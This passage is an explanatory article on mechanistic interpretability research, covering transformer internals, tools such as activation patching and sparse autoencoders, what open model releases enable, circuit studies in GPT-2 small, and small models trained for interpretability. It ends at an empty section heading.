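# Open language models with released checkpoints and training data as subjects of interpretability research

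## What interpretability research needs from a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers (also called parameters) that determine what the model does. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those weights compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart into components, guess what each one does, and test the guess.

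Interpretability research requires a model whose internals researchers can inspect, and many of the models used in the field are free to download. Open-weight models, such as those in Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, come with their final weights but not their training data. Fully open models also come with the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, are fully open. The questions a researcher can answer about a model depend heavily on what its developer released.

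### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer given the text "The capital of Poland is" first splits it into five tokens. Tokens are the units the model reads and predicts, usually words or parts of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Throughout the network, each position keeps its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

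The network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). These components read the residual stream, compute something and add the result back:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector equals the original plus the sum of what every component added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats this as central to interpretability research because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual components. The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which makes the contributions harder to calculate but doesn't change the basic account.

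Attention heads move information between positions. The vector at "is" starts with no information about Poland, so some head has to copy it there. The head computes a query from the vector at "is" and a key from the vector at each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (a "neuron"), and projects the result back to the original length. Research has linked MLP blocks to retrieving facts, so the step from "capital" and "Poland" to "Warsaw" may well happen in one or more of them.

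After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by a table called the unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. "Warsaw" should have one of the highest. The heads and MLP blocks that produce this result, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

### Five tools

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or the component's average output. If the probability of "Warsaw" falls sharply when a researcher ablates a particular head, the head mattered for this sentence. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component was unused, because transformers often have several routes to the same answer.

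Activation patching copies an internal value (an activation) from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Poland is" and again on "The capital of Kenya is", then repeats the Poland run with one activation taken from the Kenya run. Researchers usually measure the gap between the logits for "Warsaw" and "Nairobi", and the effect of the patch is the gap before patching minus the gap after. If the model now favours "Nairobi", that activation carried information about which country was named. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information travels. Researchers can also overwrite everything outside a suspected circuit to test whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. It seldom does so completely. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

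The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix before the last layer. For the prompt "The capital of Poland is", a researcher multiplies the vector at "is" by that matrix after layer 3, layer 6 and so on, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. These might be a jumble at first, then the names of cities, then "Warsaw". The method assumes that the middle layers store information in the format the output layer uses, which is often false. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Neither version shows whether later layers use the tokens it reveals.

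A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect the activation vectors at the country token in thousands of sentences, label each country as European or not, and fit a linear classifier. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it when producing "Warsaw". A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself, so a careful researcher keeps the probe simple and trains an identical one on random vectors as a baseline. For causal evidence, the researcher can delete the direction the probe found from the activations and check whether the output changes.

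Sparse autoencoders respond to a problem with the parts themselves. A single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, heads have the same defect while whole layers are too coarse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation *h* as a much longer list *z*, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds *h* from it. In its standard form, training minimises

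‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the second penalises activity in the list. Each entry of *z* is a feature. A handful might be active at "Poland", and by looking at other texts that activate the same entry, a researcher might label it "European countries". The labels deserve some suspicion. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for the study of training, cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features. They also cite work in which autoencoders gave plausible features for networks that had not been trained at all.

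### Why a chat interface is not enough

All five tools read or change numbers in the middle of a computation, and a chat interface exposes none of those numbers. A user who types "The capital of Poland is" gets back "Warsaw", with no intermediate values to patch or probe. The interface generally doesn't show the probabilities of "Warsaw" and "Kraków" either. Asking the chatbot how confident it is only produces more text, which is not guaranteed to reflect those probabilities.

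Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe two further problems that affect even studies of outward behaviour. First, the product around a language model can include hidden instructions, web search and filters, so a reply may not come from the model alone. Second, the product changes over time. On a test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. A chat interface can show that some system can do a task, but when it comes to research on mechanisms, Michaelov and colleagues answer "no" for closed models and "sometimes" for open-weight models.

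Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internal states, but that access can be remote. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, hosts open-weight models on its own machines and lets researchers inspect those states.

### What each degree of release adds

Final weights are enough for all five tools, but they capture only the end of training. Researchers can use them to find out how a model arrives at "Warsaw", but not why training produced a model that does it that way, which is the question Biderman and colleagues want the field to take up. The table lists what a developer can release, roughly in the order in which new questions open up.

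| What the developer releases | Question it opens | For "The capital of Poland is" |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Which components produce an output? | Which heads carry "Poland" to the last position? |
| Checkpoints | When did the behaviour and its mechanism appear? | At what point in training does "Warsaw" become the top prediction? |
| Training data | What in the text goes with the behaviour? | How many documents mention Poland and Warsaw together? |
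| Data order | What had the model read by a given moment? | Which texts came just before "Warsaw" took the lead? |
| Several seeds | Does a finding hold beyond one training run? | Does a second run use heads in the same layers? |
| Post-training stages | Which stage changed the behaviour? | Does the assistant version still use the same circuit? |
| Optimizer state and training code | What would different training have produced? | Does the model still learn the answer if the late texts about Poland are missing? |

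Checkpoints are useful only if they are close enough together to capture the change being studied. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, chose OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project largely for this reason. Researchers also need to check the released files. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that ten of forty checkpoints in the multilingual BLOOM family were byte-identical duplicates. It discarded both files in every matching pair because nothing showed which training step the file belonged to.

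Interpretability research needs the data order, meaning the exact sequence in which training presented the text, because a model may not have been trained on all of the released data. The standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens from a collection of 334 billion, so a count of "Warsaw" over the whole collection would slightly overstate how often the word appeared in training. The data order shows which text was used and which text came before each checkpoint. This helps researchers trace a behaviour back to particular training examples, since examples seen late in training have more influence on the final model.

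A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. With only one seed, a researcher who finds an important attention head in layer 9 cannot tell whether the training setup tends to produce it there or it arose there by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. Even when overall results are stable, individual components can differ between seeds. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of how models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, in which the layers containing the most important heads varied from seed to seed.

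Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. When a developer saves the model after each stage, researchers can see which stage introduced a behaviour. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a recent fully open release, describes separate downloads for the stages, along with the training datasets and code. A model's post-training stages can also be public when its pretraining data is not. This is true of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 and is one of the models in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how post-training affects the variety of a language a model replies in.

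The optimizer is the procedure that turns errors into weight updates, and the common ones keep running averages of past updates for every weight. Without those averages, a researcher can continue training from a checkpoint, but not exactly as the original run would have. With the averages, the code and the data order, a researcher can return to a checkpoint, change one thing and train again. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia*. They repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most masculine pronouns made feminine, and measured bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between pronoun counts and bias. But retraining takes far more computation than reading activations, and it tests only the changes someone thought to make.

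### What "controlled" means across sizes

Researchers often want to know whether a large model produces an answer such as "Warsaw" by the same mechanism as a small one. If the two models learned from different text, a difference between them could come from the size or the text. A model suite, a set of models of several sizes trained on the same text with the same method, is meant to rule out the text as a cause.

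In Pythia, all model sizes within a suite train on the same data in the same order, in batches of about two million tokens. A training step is one update of the weights, made after one batch, so by step 10,000 a model with 70 million parameters has trained on the same tokens as one with 12 billion. Biderman and colleagues prioritized this consistency over getting the best performance from each size.

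The models in a "controlled" suite can differ in more than size. The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Depth and width also vary, and not always together. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. Layer 12 is halfway up the first and three-quarters of the way up the second, so comparing the two layer by layer makes little sense. Each model trains on 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest. If the small model handles "The capital of Poland is" differently from the large one, the cause could be its capacity, its shape or how far its training had run, and the shared data order doesn't rule out any of these.

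## Working on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. OpenAI released it for researchers in February 2019 but withheld the much larger full model over fears of misuse, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It later released the larger versions in stages. Some older papers call the small model "117M" because OpenAI at first miscounted its parameters.

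At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small's weights take up about half a gigabyte, so the model runs on an ordinary laptop or in a free online notebook. A few lines of code will load it from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and overwriting activations, also supports it. Many other small models are now just as convenient, so researchers probably keep using this one because of the existing work on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why the model gets some prompts wrong, using a task chosen partly so that the findings could be compared with earlier work on the same circuit.

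### The indirect object identification circuit

Most of that earlier work builds on one task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* and looked for the attention heads that perform it. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and most of the results below use this logit difference as their measure.

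A model can solve the task with a simple rule, which is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that roughly carry out this rule. (An abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website gives the number as 28.) In the labels, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

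| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which followed the first "John", and record much the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read that record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
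| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads in reverse order, starting from the output. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so an effect could arrive through any number of later heads. Their method, path patching, changes only what one chosen receiver gets from the head. Each sentence needs a partner with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no right answer. The procedure then goes as follows:

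1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the Mary sentence again with one head's output taken from the Alice sentence and every other head held at its original value. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the Mary sentence a final time, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it compute normally.
4. Measure the change in the logit difference.

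Wang and colleagues first used the logits as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The first three heads attend mostly to "Mary", and a separate test showed that these heads copy names in general. When they simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

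This left open why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Attention depends on queries, so the next receiver was the name movers' queries, and patching showed that four heads affect them. When those four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four are called "S-inhibition" heads because they normally reduce this attention (S stands for the subject, John). They read from the second "John", and the next round of patching showed that duplicate token heads and induction heads write there. A last round showed that the induction heads depend on the previous token heads at "went".

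The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name "John" or the location of the first "John". Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in outputs from sentences with different names or a different name order. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. On this scale, location matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model predicted "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary".

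Surprisingly, knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over. Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest backup heads. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, but one of the others mainly copies the wrong name.

### How good is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with three scores. M denotes the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences.

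Faithfulness is measured by the gap between the model's score, F(M), and the circuit's score, F(C). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. People usually quote this figure, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a smaller circuit of 13 heads had a gap of only 0.1 even though it left out the backup and negative heads.

Completeness tests whether the circuit is missing parts. If the model has two independent routes to "Mary" and the circuit includes only one, the circuit can still look faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both, the model still works and the circuit doesn't. So for any set of heads K, the gap between F(M without K) and F(C without K) should be small. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the K with the largest gap, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as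 the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves something out, but it was hard to identify what, because the sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from several classes.

Minimality requires that, for each head, there is some set K such that removing the head along with K gives a substantially different result from removing K alone. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were around 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

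The scores also provide little information about the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running normally. Knocking out every MLP block after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

### What later studies changed

Later work has mostly confirmed the heads in the original circuit but made weaker claims about how much they explain. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), for example, searched for the circuit automatically and reported "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original.

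In 2022, Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head suppresses that prediction. This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains part of the backup behaviour, because once the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly enough to trigger the suppression.

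The 87% figure has proved less reliable. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recomputed it with small changes to the method, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, or using activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Some variants gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did, and others gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single method, so an average of 87% can include many sentences on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently.

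Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case where the way a circuit is tested causes it to give the right answer. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the second clause, so that both names appear twice. An algorithm that discards repeated names would then have none left, so the circuit should fail. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's was 2.72. With a third "Mary", the model's fell to 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17. This happens because testing the circuit cuts off the duplicate-detecting heads from every name except the second "John". In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John", but in the isolated circuit it has only "John" to suppress. The circuit's components carried over to the longer sentences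 better than its algorithm did, since a new circuit search on those sentences found all the original heads again, with some extra connections.

The most recent result is probably the most damaging. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the rare sentences where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. The circuit matched more than 97% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. It usually gives the right name where the model does not, so it cannot explain those errors. Three automatically discovered circuits had the same problem, matching between 11.4% and 41.7% of errors. When the model errs, it tends to prefer the wrong name only slightly, and such cases are harder to match, but a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with equally close correct answers.

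Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the missing behaviour by restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Restoring random heads or biasing the circuit towards the repeated name worked less well. The original circuit is therefore a poor guide to when the model will fail at this task, although it explains fairly well how the model succeeds.

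### The greater-than circuit

The second well-known GPT-2 small circuit relies on MLP blocks, which the first study did not cover. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a valid next token. GPT-2 small put 81.7 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones.

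Path patching, with "01" as the start year in the partner sentence, pointed to seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads carry "32" to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks then raise the probability of years above it. Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. In the block that Hanna and colleagues examined most closely, the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons together roughly compute "greater than", though no single neuron does. When only the circuit received the real start year, the probability difference was 72.7 points, or about 89% of the original.

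The circuit works on some other prompts, such as those about price ranges, but it also activates on some where it shouldn't. Given a war that *ended* in 1732 and started in "17", the model still predicts a number above 32. When the prompt is "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats "32", using entirely different components. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorized answers and real arithmetic.

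### What GPT-2 small cannot support

Those failures limit research in practice, because a circuit study needs a behaviour that the model performs reliably, and GPT-2 small has few interesting ones. This is one reason some researchers now advise newcomers to start with newer models. Hanna and colleagues had to design a task simple enough for GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats a warning from Sharkey and colleagues about "streetlight interpretability", in which methods developed on easy tasks may not work on the complicated behaviour that matters for safety.

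OpenAI's release also limits research on GPT-2 small. OpenAI described the training data as 40 gigabytes of internet text but never published it, so researchers can't count how often names repeat in it or look for the sentences from which the model learned about years. The amount of training is also uncertain. For *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) trained similar models from scratch, some of which predicted test text better than OpenAI's small model but did worse after fine-tuning on instructions. Thomas suspects that OpenAI trained its model on far more data than such a small model would normally get, but could only infer this.

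OpenAI also published no checkpoints from the middle of training. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) supplied a substitute through its Mistral project (no relation to the French company). The project trained five models the size of GPT-2 small and five the size of GPT-2 medium, each with a different seed, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's data. Each run lasted 400,000 steps and produced 610 checkpoints. The full set came to 22 terabytes, so at first only a small part was public and researchers had to ask for the rest. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* explains how to download a single checkpoint by name.

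Researchers can use the Stanford models to study how name mover heads form, but not to find out when head 9.9 became one in OpenAI's model, which was trained in a different run on different text. The Stanford models also compute attention slightly differently. Their training runs kept crashing when attention values grew too large for 16-bit numbers, so the team rescaled the attention calculation and ran it at higher precision.

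### One specimen or a shared subject?

Wang and colleagues defended their narrow focus by comparing it to biology, where detailed work on a model organism such as the fruit fly often applies more widely. The history of their circuit supports part of this argument. Miller, Nainani, Zhang and their colleagues all studied the same weights and heads, so differences between models could not explain any conflict with the original results. Errors in the original would have been hard to find if every paper had studied a new model. The task has also become a common test for other architectures. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), for example, applied it to a model that isn't a transformer.

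But biologists have a theory, common descent, that explains why flies resemble other animals and helps them judge which findings should carry over. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that interpretability research has no coherent equivalent. Language models share architectures and training objectives, which is some reason to expect similar mechanisms but not enough to predict which details will recur. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found that a different GPT-2 small result, on how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt, did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B.

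Researchers have begun to build AI agents that do interpretability work, and a circuit with a published answer is an attractive test for them, but an agent that appears to discover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a reply in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including classes and head numbers, though it credits the work to Anthropic when the authors were mostly at Redwood Research.

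Research on grammar in language models is also heavily concentrated on one model, Google's BERT, which was released in 2018 and reads text in both directions to fill in missing words. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles containing 3,074 separate results. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%. Graichen and colleagues attribute this to BERT's early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions. GPT-2 small was also released early and suits many questions. Because BERT is so dominant, much of what the field knows about grammar in language models comes from a kind of model that works differently from today's chatbots, and only 13% of the studies compared the two kinds.

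No one appears to have published a similar count for mechanistic interpretability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that most circuit studies used small models, such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, but gives no figures. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, lists papers by component, method, venue and year, but not by model. Graichen and colleagues see syntax research moving towards a wider range of models. Without a count, we have only impressions of whether circuit research is doing the same.

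## Training small models for interpretability research

OpenAI released the final weights of GPT-2 small, but not its training data or any checkpoints from the middle of training. A researcher who trains a model has all of these. If the model is small enough, the researcher can also inspect every weight and repeat the training run with a different seed, or with one change to the data or architecture. But these small models can do very little, and their designers chose many of their properties to make them easier to study.

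### Models with attention only

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with transformers with zero, one or two layers and no MLP blocks. They hoped to find patterns they could later look for in larger models.

A zero-layer model has only the lookup table for tokens, *W_E*, and the unembedding matrix, *W_U*. It can't move information between positions, so it has to predict each token from the one before, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one layer of attention heads gives the following formula for the logits at position *i*, ignoring layer normalisation:

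logits at *i* = *W_U W_E t_i* + Σ_h Σ_j *A^h_ij* (*W_U W^h_OV W_E*) *t_j*

Here *t_j* is the token at position *j*, *A^h_ij* is the share of its attention that head *h* gives to position *j*, and *W^h_OV* determines what the head copies. The first term is the zero-layer model. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries show how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. A similar matrix shows which tokens attend to which. Together, these matrices describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, a head might raise the logit of "Warsaw" when the current token is "in" and "Poland" appeared earlier. A researcher can read these patterns from the weights without running the model on any text.

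With two layers, heads can use the output of earlier heads, which makes induction heads possible. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. To predict "Smith", a head has to attend to the token that followed the earlier "Mary". It can identify that token only if a head in a previous layer has copied information about "Mary" into the vector at "Smith". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They called the absence of MLP blocks "a major weakness" of their work and explained that they had made much less progress in understanding those blocks.

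Neel Nanda, one of the authors, later released a set of small models that included attention-only ones. Heimersheim and Janiak, in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, searched for text that the four-layer model predicted much better than the three-layer one. They found a good example in the documentation of Python functions. A function might list the arguments "load, size, files, last", and the documentation then describes them in order, starting each line with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the next argument should be "files". The model got such cases right about 75% of the time, partly as follows:

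1. In the list, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it on to "files". The vector at "files" now contains the fact that "size" came before it.
2. In the documentation, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. At the third ":param", it attends to "size", which followed the previous ":param", and copies it.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend from the third ":param" to "files", where the information about "size" matches, and raise the logit of "files".

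Even in this tiny model, head 1.4 does two jobs in the same prompt. The circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. The model seemed to have other ways of solving the task, so Heimersheim and Janiak added arguments to the list to rule some of them out, and accuracy fell to 56%. The three-layer attention-only model may have failed just because it had too little training or too few heads, since the algorithm seems to need only three layers and three-layer models with MLP blocks could do the task.

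### TinyStories and SimpleStories

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) simplified the training data instead of the architecture. Models the size of GPT-2 small rarely write more than a few coherent words, and Eldan and Li suspected this was because their training text covers too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about two million short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Without further constraints, the stories were very similar, so each request included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, and random features such as dialogue or a bad ending. For example, a request for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a bad ending produced a story in which a roof falls on a girl's decorations.

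Most of the models had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, one to eight layers, and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Each took at most 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. Eldan and Li asked GPT-4 to give marks out of ten to the models' continuations of about 50 story openings. In this table, width is the length of the vector at each position.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening |
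|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 layer, width 768 | 7.35 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| TinyStories, 8 layers, width 768 | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.40 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

This comparison favours the TinyStories models, since it only tests children's stories and the grader helped write their training data. Still, the models are coherent enough for researchers to study more than grammar. Wider models got more facts right, while deeper ones kept better track of the story. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother refused to get a dog, and the text ends with "so instead she asked". A model with 2.5 million parameters continued with "her mom if she could have a dog", and one with 33 million with "her dad for a cat". Eldan and Li also thought that attention heads and neurons had clearer roles than in larger models,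 based mainly on examples of when they were active.

The stories in TinyStories are quite repetitive. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara et al., 2025) reports that 59% of them contain "once upon a time", and that the dataset also has duplicates and stray characters. The paper introduces a replacement, SimpleStories, with about two million stories each in English and Japanese, all written by GPT-4o mini. Each prompt specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, as well as the part of speech and first letter of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of them.

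The settings also serve as labels, so a researcher can select stories about a subject such as betrayal. The labels are rough, though. When Finke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to identify the settings from the stories, it got the topic right 49% of the time and the style 14.5% of the time.

The SimpleStories models have 1.25 million to 35 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each trains in 12 hours or less on one processor. A GPT-based grader scored the largest above a TinyStories model with nearly twice as many parameters. Much of this improvement came from the vocabulary, which Finke and colleagues built around common English prefixes and suffixes. Using it in place of GPT-2's vocabulary raised the coherence score by 26.7 points on a 100-point scale.

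### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, and each neuron is connected to every entry of the residual stream. After every training step, the team kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

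All of the models were trained on Python code. To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed all other nodes at their average activation and counted the edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model.

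The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. This circuit is much more detailed than those from GPT-2 small, whose parts are mostly whole heads and MLP blocks.

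Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes its predictions worse. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. Other researchers have since used milder versions of the method. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026)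 trained models of about 416 million parameters, with up to 90% of the weights set to zero, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs.

Some independent evidence suggests that sparsity makes individual weights easier to understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model and 9.6% from a sparse SimpleStories model, compared with 1.5% from a dense SimpleStories model and 0.4% from Pythia-70M. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short explanation that passed the test.

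The evidence about circuits is less secure. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on SimpleStories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size, but also found that the search for circuits can produce ones the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, which makes no sense in English. About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 to choose correctly between "she" and "he".

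Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun matched the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model still got 81% of those cases right. Drori usually set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. These results are evidence against the search method, but not necessarily against sparse training.

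### Interpretability constraints at 8 billion parameters

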